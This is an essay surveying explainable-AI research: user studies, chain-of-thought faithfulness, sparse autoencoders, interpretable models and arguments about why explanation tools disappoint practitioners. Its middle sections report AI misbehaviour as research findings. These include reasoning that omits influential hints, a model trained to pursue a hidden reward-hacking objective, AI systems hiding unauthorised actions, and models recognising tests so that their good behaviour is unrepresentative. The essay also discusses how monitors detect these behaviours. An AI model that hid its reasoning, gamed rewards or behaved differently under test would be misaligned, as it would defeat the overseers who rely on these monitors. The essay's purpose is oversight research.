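| An assumption reversed | 36% | 40% |
| Rewritten by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Rewritten by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Rewritten by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Overall | 61.4% | 63.4% |

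The explanations raised people's average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale but barely improved their accuracy, adding about 15 correct predictions out of 700. If the predictions were independent, the 95% interval for the accuracy gain would run from roughly −3 to +7 percentage points, so there may have been no real gain. When the changed question reversed an assumption, people did worse than a coin toss even with the explanation.

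Hong and Roth conclude that self-explanations help users understand a model's behaviour, but most of their support comes from language models standing in for users. Explanations raised the accuracy of a weaker model by about 30 points and that of a stronger one by about 15. But on the questions that people also answered, the model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The large gains are therefore poor evidence about human users.

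The participants' notes suggest that an explanation helped them when it stated a criterion that also applied to the changed question. For example, one participant used an explanation that mentioned free school lunches for eligible students to work out how the model would answer about other students. The notes also suggest that a vivid but irrelevant detail could mislead them. Another participant read a comparison between mail carriers and more dangerous jobs, and inferred that the model would call police work dangerous.

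### What written reasoning leaves out

A chain of thought may also omit something that affected the answer. To measure this, researchers add a hint to a question, such as a remark that points to one of the options. If the hint makes the model switch to that option, they check whether the written reasoning mentions it. In tests from 2025, according to the reference site Longterm Wiki, models mentioned such hints 25% to 39% of the time, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet the lowest at 25%. A developer who relied on the reasoning to learn what influenced the answer would have missed the hint in most cases.

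The hint test is a hard test of written reasoning because a model can use a hint without writing anything down. Written reasoning is probably most informative on difficult tasks, because if a model can solve a long problem only by writing out the steps, those steps have to be in the text.

That advantage is shrinking as models improve. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. These comparisons show the direction of change, but they don't provide an omission rate to compare with the 25% from 2025. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques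 could degrade as AI develops.

Follow-up questions can fill some gaps in an explanation. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that a model should infer what a user already knows and adapt its explanations during a conversation. They think this suits teaching people and introducing AI systems into society, but is less suitable for high-stakes cases in which the model might be deceptive, because a conversation can miss important behaviour. The approach is also hard to evaluate, since the user's replies are part of the method and conversations vary. Their examples are hypothetical illustrations of what such a dialogue might do.

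### Splitting internal activity into features

Researchers who don't want to rely on a model's own account can examine its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Many explainability researchers now work this way. Of the 617 papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues analysed, 31% were about concept-based explanations, including tools for finding concepts in activations, and 18% were about feature attribution. But 70.6% of the users they surveyed had used feature attribution. Much of the research has therefore moved away from the tools that people most commonly use.

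One number in an activation rarely has a clear meaning by itself. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to re-express the whole list in terms of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. A common version turns the activation $h$ into feature strengths $z$ and then rebuilds it:

$$z=\max(0,\,W_1h+b_1),\qquad \hat h=W_2z+b_2$$

Training adjusts the numbers in $W_1$, $W_2$, $b_1$ and $b_2$ to minimise

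$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i z_i$$

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many features at once. A researcher then looks at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and labels the feature, for example as "questions about employment". If the method works well, the developer of the banking chatbot could see that this feature was active when the chatbot refused to discuss the credit score.

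Researchers hoped that these features would also be useful for practical tasks. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, which tested whether the features helped detect harmful intent in users' messages. Some messages contained jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safety training. The detectors had to detect harmful intent even when the jailbreaks were not in their training examples.

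Smith and colleagues compared sparse autoencoders with a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of a model's activations, fitted to labelled examples. They expected a detector built from a few readable autoencoder features to be less likely than the probe to learn accidental patterns. But the probes were nearly perfect and the autoencoders did worse, so the team gave basic research on them a lower priority.

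Wu and colleagues' *AxBench* (2025) tested steering, which means altering a model's activations so that its replies include a chosen concept. Sparse autoencoders again did worse than simple baselines, including asking for the concept in the prompt.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested sparse autoencoders for a wider range of uses. They sometimes outperformed other methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a collection of other methods gave no consistent improvement. They looked promising for finding spurious correlations and poor-quality data until the researchers got similar results with simpler methods. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the researchers say that this pattern misled them repeatedly and that they had wanted sparse autoencoders to succeed. Their paper lists earlier successes, such as removing bias from a classifier, but notes that each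 of those studies examined one example in detail and that some had weaker baselines than others.

Sparse autoencoders may also miss some features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data with known features, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. Real activations may be easier or harder to separate, but nobody knows their true features, so the same check isn't possible.

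More recent results are somewhat more favourable to the method. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) found that sparse autoencoders could come close to LoRA, a lightweight form of retraining, on the *AxBench* tasks. They selected and labelled features with a supervised procedure, using examples whose correct label was known. This strengthens the case for using the features to steer a model, but it weakens the method's original appeal, which was that people would not need to say in advance what they were looking for.

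An autoencoder may not be necessary. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used individual neurons, the model's own internal units, without extra training. The selected neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. They detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples.

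The tests of detection and steering may be unfair to sparse autoencoders because a probe can find only what somebody has already thought of and labelled, whereas a sparse autoencoder might reveal a feature nobody suspected. The results on spurious correlations weaken this defence but don't refute it. A better test would be to give people a model with a fault they don't know about and see whether the tool helps them find it.

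### Searching for a hidden objective

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a test in 2025. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective of producing whatever the scoring systems used in training would rate highly, even where those systems were wrong. They asked four teams to find out what was odd about the model. Three succeeded, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only converse with the model, failed.

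This is good evidence that access matters, but it is less clear how much the sparse autoencoders contributed. The successful teams could inspect the training data as well as the model's internals, and the data contained descriptions of the errors the model had learned to exploit.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later used the same model to test a tool that turns activations into ordinary sentences. As Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains, the output of earlier tools such as sparse autoencoders is itself complex and still needs interpretation. A natural language autoencoder has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

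1. The first part receives an activation $h$ and writes a description of it.
2. The second part receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation as $\hat h$.
3. Training rewards both parts when $\hat h$ is close to $h$.

The measure of success is the share of the variation in activations that survives the round trip:

$$1-\frac{\text{average of }\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\text{average of }\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

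Here $\bar h$ is the average activation. A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing that average, and 1 means it is perfect. The versions that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested reached scores of 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective does not directly require the description to be true or even readable. To keep it readable, the researchers first train the part that writes the description on summaries by another language model, then penalise it for drifting too far. Dubach (2026), in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, points out that readers get the impression of seeing a model's private thoughts partly because the instructions for those summaries asked for text that sounded like a model's thoughts.

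The descriptions also contain false details. For a text about a historical dynasty, the tool may name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in descriptions for several neighbouring words. They use the tool to form hypotheses, then use other methods to confirm them.

In one such check, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet about someone who grabbed a carrot. Before the model began the second line, the description of its activations mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, turned both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations. The second line then ended in "mouse" or "house" only about half the time, but this shows that the description had captured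 something that affected the output.

The unexpected Russian replies are an even better example, because the investigation traced them to the training data. The descriptions suggested that the model had inferred from slight, misleading cues that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to a batch of faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language.

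AI agents that used the new tool to investigate the model with the hidden objective did better than agents without it, and could succeed without seeing the training data. According to Dubach, they succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, four to five times as often as the baselines, but still failed in at least 85% of attempts.

### From full explanation to monitoring

The developers of these tools now value them most as safety monitors. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full account of how its models work, but has shifted towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar change by Google DeepMind's team a year earlier, from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems.

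Lindsey gives two main reasons. The first is that written reasoning may become less informative. The second is that AI systems have already attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators need to know what was happening inside a model at the time, and the model's own account is weak evidence if it may have been hiding something.

Translating activations into text has proved more practical than explaining a model completely. Anthropic now uses tools that do this to monitor models in everyday use, but Lindsey says that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A monitor can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong, because a person can investigate what it flags, so false details do less harm there than in a letter to a customer.

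Such monitors check, among other things, for signs that the model has identified a situation as a test, which might make its good behaviour there unrepresentative. Dubach reports that the descriptions contained such signs in 26% of transcripts from SWE-bench, a set of programming tests, and in under 1% of ordinary conversations. Nobody can check these figures directly against what the model internally represents, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the test inputs to be more realistic. The signs became less frequent, as they should if the measure works.

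Simpler tools can do part of this work. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect when a model is cheating to get a high score instead of doing its task. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in this result, but the result fits the evidence from Smith and colleagues that probes work well when people know what to look for. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) present an improved version of the Jacobian lens, which reads concepts from a model's middle layers with a calculation based on slopes.

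### What each tool can do for a practitioner

Most companies that build on language models can't use these internal tools, because they rent access to a model and see only the text it produces. Companies that run a model with public weights have more options, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released trained autoencoders for several such models.

| Tool | What the user needs | Goal it serves | Main limit for that goal |
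|---|---|---|---|
| Test sets and prompt changes | The application itself | Debugging | Can repair a fault without revealing the cause |
| Self-explanations | A chance to ask the model | Stakeholder communication | Can raise confidence much more than understanding |
| Probes | Activations and labelled examples | Debugging known faults | Miss whatever nobody has labelled |
| Sparse autoencoders | Activations and a trained autoencoder | Debugging unknown faults | Often no better than simpler methods |
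| Activations turned into text | Activations and two extra models | Debugging unknown faults | False details, so findings need confirmation |

Even a company with access can't tell from an explanation what to change. In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez (2026) argues that current methods "rarely connect understanding to action" and proposes a system in which a doctor or banker could ask about a model's behaviour, get an answer in familiar terms and order a specific correction. This is a research plan, and the practitioners Lee and Kahng interviewed were still making such corrections by rewriting prompts.

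No tool in the table works well for justification. If a lender used a language model to recommend refusing loans, the model's stated reasons might leave out factors that influenced the recommendation, and a description of its activations might contain invented details. European law requires that applicants be told the procedure actually applied, and neither kind of explanation would reliably provide it.

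The lender could still change the applicant's debt in the file and run the model again, as with any other model. But language models usually generate text partly at random, so the lender would have to run both the original file and the changed one many times and compare how often each led to a refusal. If the original file led to a refusal in seven out of ten runs, the applicant could fairly ask why the decision depended on chance.

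## Competing accounts of why the gap persists

Practitioners have had similar trouble explaining loan models, X-ray classifiers and language models, which suggests a cause that isn't specific to any one method. Researchers disagree about the cause. Some blame research that never settles what an explanation is for. Others blame complex models, tools designed without input from their users, the demand for explanations itself, or the habit of treating tentative evidence as proof.

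### Methods without a defined purpose

Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that the field has worked in the wrong order:

1. Nobody can tell whether an explanation method works without knowing what it should achieve.
2. Most research proposes methods without defining that precisely.
3. Results therefore don't build on one another, and practitioners inherit many methods with no good basis for choosing between them.

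Moshkovitz and colleagues support the second premise with their count of 617 conference papers, of which 77% proposed a new method, 11% defined explainability formally and 11% included a user study. A language model did the counting, based on what each paper claimed. When the researchers checked 25 of its answers by hand, they agreed with 22, so its accuracy could plausibly be from 70% to 96%. New methods are clearly common, but the two 11% figures are less certain because they are no larger than the error rate in that check.

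The surplus of methods extends beyond tools like SHAP to models that are interpretable by construction. Half of the papers were mainly about such models, and only a quarter were mainly about post-hoc explanation. At least 27% must therefore have both proposed a new method and concerned interpretable models. Most of the 617 papers (76%) claimed to show a concrete benefit, such as debugging a model. So most researchers have a purpose in mind, but few define it precisely enough for an experiment to show that the method failed.

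It can even be unclear what needs explaining. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) distinguishes explaining a model's prediction from explaining the thing it predicts. "Why is this borrower a risk?" could be a question about the model's output of 0.60 or about the borrower's finances, and SHAP explains only the model's output.

SHAP doesn't fit this account well, because it has a precise definition and most people in Kaur and colleagues' survey still couldn't say what its scores meant. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) could explain this, because it distinguishes a method's mathematical form from its interpretation, meaning a clear link to a question that people ask. The paper compares attribution with computability. In the 1930s, mathematicians defined "computable" in several ways that proved equivalent, which suggests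 that they had captured the same idea. Attribution methods are all meant to show which features matter, but they give different answers. A counterfactual explanation does have an interpretation, because its formula matches the question "What would have to change to get a different result?"

Moshkovitz and colleagues consider three reasons not to focus on theoretical foundations: existing methods may be too flawed to build a theory on, new methods may help practitioners sooner, and theory may follow practice, as it did in deep learning. They reply that foundations need not be theorems about existing methods, and that neglecting foundations for quick results is short-sighted. They add that deep learning had measurable gains to guide it, while explanation research lacks "a clear empirical signal of progress".

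Researchers can tell how well an explanation tool works when they test it on a task with a known answer. In such tests, sparse autoencoders did worse than simple baselines at detecting and steering concepts, while natural language autoencoders did better than their baselines at uncovering a hidden objective. The claim that researchers lack this feedback is therefore too broad. It fits feature attribution much better, since measures of faithfulness conflict and trials with clinicians have had mixed results.

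As a remedy, Moshkovitz and colleagues propose a checklist for research papers that includes a precise objective, claims that an experiment could refute, a test of faithfulness, a real use, and an evaluation with the intended users. They also want researchers to confirm, before relying on an automatic metric, that it predicts how well people do a particular job. This would help practitioners choose a tool for that job, but they still wouldn't know what a score means. As Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg point out, nobody would run a benchmark to decide between the mean and the median, because they measure different things.

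### Complex models where simple ones would do

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, would remove the need for post-hoc explanation altogether. (Rudin also co-wrote the paper by Moshkovitz and colleagues, so the two accounts are compatible.) The argument is roughly this:

1. An explanation that simplifies a complex model must be wrong somewhere, because a perfect one could replace the model.
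2. An explanation that is sometimes wrong isn't good enough when someone's health or liberty is at stake.
3. If the data consist of meaningful features, an interpretable model is usually as accurate as a complex one.
4. Such decisions should therefore use interpretable models.

The main example is COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Rudin reports that three rules based on age, sex and past offences are about as accurate as COMPAS on data from a Florida county. COMPAS also needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three. But COMPAS is a black box because its maker keeps it secret, and Rudin says it might be readable if published, so the example is better evidence against secrecy than against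 complexity.

The first premise also applies only to explanations that stand in for the whole model. "You would have got the loan with low debt" leaves out nearly everything about the lender's model but is still exactly true of it. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025) argue in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* that an explanation can be useful without reproducing the model's reasoning, much as idealised models help scientists understand things they don't describe literally.

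The third premise has held up well for data in tables. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compares six methods on 40 datasets by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. An explainable boosting machine, a modern generalized additive model, averaged 0.919, and two popular kinds of boosted trees averaged 0.917. Its lead came from the 16 artificial datasets. On the 24 real ones, the published averages imply that the three methods were within about 0.001 of one another. The paper's own, more compact models trailed the leaders by 0.6 to 1.4 percentage points. There seems to be a small trade-off between accuracy and brevity, and an additive model with dozens of curves may not be easy to read.

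*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) reports a similar result for heart disease. The explainable boosting machine scored 0.843, and boosted trees, a neural network and a foundation model (a large network already trained on many other tables) scored between 0.843 and 0.844. The explainable boosting machine processed 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, while the foundation model took 19 minutes.

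Results from one medical task can't establish that interpretable models will keep up everywhere. *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark of 51 real datasets, found that newer neural networks and foundation models match or outperform boosted trees. A model that only matches boosted trees may therefore perform worse than the best available model.

Rudin argues that readability can even improve accuracy. On a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of one another on fixed data. The larger gains came when the team could read the results and correct errors they noticed in the data. This is one researcher's experience without a comparison group, but it is consistent with the asthma rule in the pneumonia case.

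None of this helps someone who needs a language model, such as a bank that runs a chatbot, because language models have no known interpretable equivalent. A lender that scores applications from a table can do without a language model.

In *Explain to Question not to Justify*, Biecek and Samek (2024) object to dividing models into interpretable ones and black boxes. They say that as few as ten parameters can make a model hard to analyse, and that the label "transparent" encourages people to assume a model is free of bias.

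The greater satisfaction of the nine people in Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey who used only interpretable models doesn't prove that such models work better. The group was small and experienced, and eight of the nine wanted to understand patterns in data, compared with 59% of the post-hoc users. Almost any insight can feel like success at that goal. Nine other respondents, half of all those who used interpretable models, also used post-hoc tools. A fair test would compare both approaches among similar people with the same problem, then check whether what they learned was true.

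Rudin suggests two rules. The stricter one would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. The milder one would make organisations report how accurate an interpretable model is at the same task. A ban would require regulators to define "equally well". The heart disease researchers allowed a difference of 0.005, and the additive model fell within it. A rule that allowed no difference would have favoured the foundation model because of its 0.001 advantage. The milder rule needs no such definition and would at least make organisations try an interpretable model, though Rudin admits that building a good one takes expertise many of them lack.

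### Tools designed without their users

Research on human-computer interaction puts the fault between the tool and its reader:

1. Whether something explains a model depends on what the reader knows and is trying to do.
2. Researchers and engineers design explanation tools around what they find clear themselves.
3. Other people seldom learn to read the output.
4. They therefore misread it or can't use it.

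Miller argued in 2017 that most of the field relied on researchers' own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) goes further and argues that a text or diagram counts as an explanation only if it has a good effect on a particular person. It describes how many early expert systems, which reasoned from rules written by people, gave explanations that put those rules into words. These explanations proved inadequate even though the rules were the system's real logic, so readable models may not be enough by themselves.

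*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) describes how explanations fall short when engineers hand over their work. The engineers supply a ranked list of influential features and believe they have been transparent. The managers or doctors who receive the list want to know why one feature matters more than another, what would happen if they intervened, and whether they can trust the data in all conditions, but they can't learn any of this from a ranking.

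Researchers rarely check whether people can use what they build. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched 18,254 papers and found 128 with a human study, or 0.7%. Moshkovitz and colleagues' figure is much higher, at 11%, but still low for a field whose purpose is to explain things to people. The figures differ partly because the two groups searched different literatures. Suh and colleagues also looked for studies only among the 253 papers whose wording suggested human involvement, so they may have missed some.

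Designing for users may produce explanations that people like but that don't improve their decisions. In He and colleagues' loan experiment, the conversational assistant made people much more likely to follow the AI when it was wrong. A defender of this approach can fairly reply that good design means testing what people do with an explanation, and that such an assistant would fail the test.

Training has limits too. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg compare explanations with p-values, which scientists still often misinterpret even though p-values have a precise meaning that universities teach. They conclude that most explanation tools will mainly be useful to experts. Biecek and Samek argue that a tool for developers doesn't need approval from the general public, and that testing a radiologists' tool on medical students could produce misleading results.

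The remedy depends on who the explanation is for. For managers, applicants and most doctors, designers should start with the questions these people ask and measure whether the answers improve their decisions. For data scientists, who will go on using SHAP, it makes more sense to teach what the scores mean and test whether they have learned it. This would take more than a printed tutorial, since Kaur and colleagues gave one to every participant and most still missed the faults in the data.

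### Explanation as the wrong means

Some philosophers and medical researchers think that practitioners are asking for the wrong thing. Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, argues that the word has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people usually want interpretability for the sake of something else. The case runs as follows:

1. People want explanations in order to achieve other ends, such as safe treatment or fair lending.
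2. Tests and records of outcomes can often show directly whether a system achieves them.
3. Knowing how a model reached an output doesn't show that the output is right.
4. Where direct evidence is available, people should ask for that instead.

Medicine already relies to a large extent on treatments whose workings aren't understood. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. Persuasive explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because a theory of breast cancer implied that removing more tissue would prevent recurrence, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, are similarly sceptical of explanations in medical AI. Hatherley and colleagues summarise them as stressing that an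 explanation of a model's output doesn't show that a doctor ought to accept it.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide to a single disputed case, however. Suppose that a model makes the right yes-or-no diagnosis for 90% of patients and a doctor for 80%, and that their errors are independent. On average, they will disagree on 26 patients in every 100. The model will be right in 18 of these cases and the doctor in eight. Based on overall accuracy alone, the doctor should defer to the model every time, and would then get those eight patients wrong. An explanation that helped the doctor recognise them would be valuable.

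Trials are needed to determine whether explanations help. Hatherley and colleagues cite an experiment in which heatmaps made radiologists 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions, because they became better at telling when to overrule the AI. In Jabbour and colleagues' larger study, heatmaps did not reliably protect clinicians against a biased model. Outcome evidence can therefore show where explanations are worth having, and it need not replace them.

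The pneumonia model from the 1990s is a harder case for this account. It predicted that asthmatic patients were less likely to die, which was correct for the hospital's records, so it would have passed a test against them. A trial in which the model decided whom to admit would have exposed the danger, but it would have harmed patients. Critics of explanation can rightly reply that the records were the wrong test, because the asthmatic patients in them had received intensive care. But the researchers only knew to worry about this because they had read the model's rule about asthma.

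Test results also don't show whether a rule is acceptable. Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI* describes the protests in England when students learned that a simple algorithm had set their exam results based partly on their schools' past performance. The article uses the case to show that understanding a system doesn't make people trust it. But the students could object to the rule only because they knew what it was, and they could not have learned that from an accuracy figure.

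The practical remedy is to ask for error rates by subgroup, trials in the intended setting and monitoring after launch. Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* sets a sensible limit on the demand for explanations in medicine, arguing that opacity matters to the extent that it stops people from ensuring that a model works in new settings or from making good decisions with it.

### Leads mistaken for proof

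It is also possible that the tools are reasonably good and that people expect the wrong thing of them:

1. Post-hoc tools are a cheap way to find things worth checking.
2. A lead can be useful even if most leads are wrong, provided that someone checks them.
3. Practitioners often treat the output as a finding, especially when they have to justify a decision.
4. The tools therefore disappoint people who expect proof.

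Suppose a model has 200 features, four of them faulty, and a tool flags 20, including two of the faulty ones. A developer who checks the flagged features will find one fault per ten checks, compared with about one per 50 when checking at random. Nine out of ten flags are wrong and the tool misses half of the faults, but it makes the search five times as efficient. Rudin writes that nobody can trust explanations if a tenth of them are wrong. That is a good standard for a letter telling an applicant why they were refused, but it is much too strict for this search.

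Critics of the tools accept some of this. Rudin says that even a post-hoc explanation would have exposed one neural network's reliance on the word "portable" in X-ray images. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, a report on a talk by Ghassemi, explanations can and should help people audit AI systems for flaws and biases.

Biecek and Samek want more research on explanations that help developers question a model, and less emphasis on those that justify it to users. They found that recent surveys of the field mostly discuss trust, ethics and users' rights. But Bhatt and colleagues found that most explanations organisations had deployed went to engineers. Practitioners who learn about the tools from this literature may well expect them to justify decisions, although the tools' most established use is checking models.

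Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about sparse autoencoders in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*. Sparse autoencoders did badly at detecting concepts that researchers had named in advance, because an autoencoder only reconstructs the model's activations, and the reconstruction can't contain more information about a concept than the activations do. They worked when researchers didn't know which concept they were looking for, such as when studying what makes people click on a headline.

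This defence could become an excuse, because its supporters can blame any failure on someone who expected proof. Exploration also has a poor record of finding faults that nobody suspects, such as the blurred backgrounds in Adebayo and colleagues' tests, even though it should be most valuable for these faults. Supporters therefore need to show, in tests like the search for a hidden objective, that a tool leads to more confirmed discoveries than a simpler method does in the same time.

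*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) recommends using explanations to propose hypotheses, testing those hypotheses with other methods, and being extra cautious when explanations disagree. For the lender, this would mean letting developers use SHAP to decide what to investigate, setting aside time to confirm what they find, and keeping unconfirmed scores out of letters to applicants.

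### What would tell the accounts apart

Each account predicts that a different change would help practitioners most, even if nothing else changed:

| Main cause of the gap | Change that should help most | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Undefined purpose | A method that answers the user's exact question | Counterfactuals suit refused applicants better than scores do, but the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues doesn't report satisfaction by method |
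| Complex models | An interpretable model for the same task | People read an additive model's charts more accurately than SHAP's, but could still accept a corrupted curve |
| Poor design and training | The same information, redesigned for readers who have learned to use it | Text makes explanations easier to read, but conversation increased overreliance |
| The wrong means | Test results instead of explanations | Developers of language-model applications already work mainly from test sets, with mixed success |
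| Leads taken as proof | The same tool, used only to suggest what to check | People who wanted to understand data were happier than people who wanted to justify decisions, but they were in different studies |

Kaur and colleagues' exercise could distinguish between these predictions if it had more groups. All participants would look for the same planted faults, but researchers would randomly assign them to use SHAP alone, SHAP with proper training, an additive model, a method built for the question at hand, or only error rates by subgroup. Another group would use SHAP but have to confirm each suspicion by changing the data and running the model again. Comparison with a group that had no tool would show whether any of these helped. The researchers would need to count false alarms as well as faults found, because a group that flagged everything would otherwise score best.
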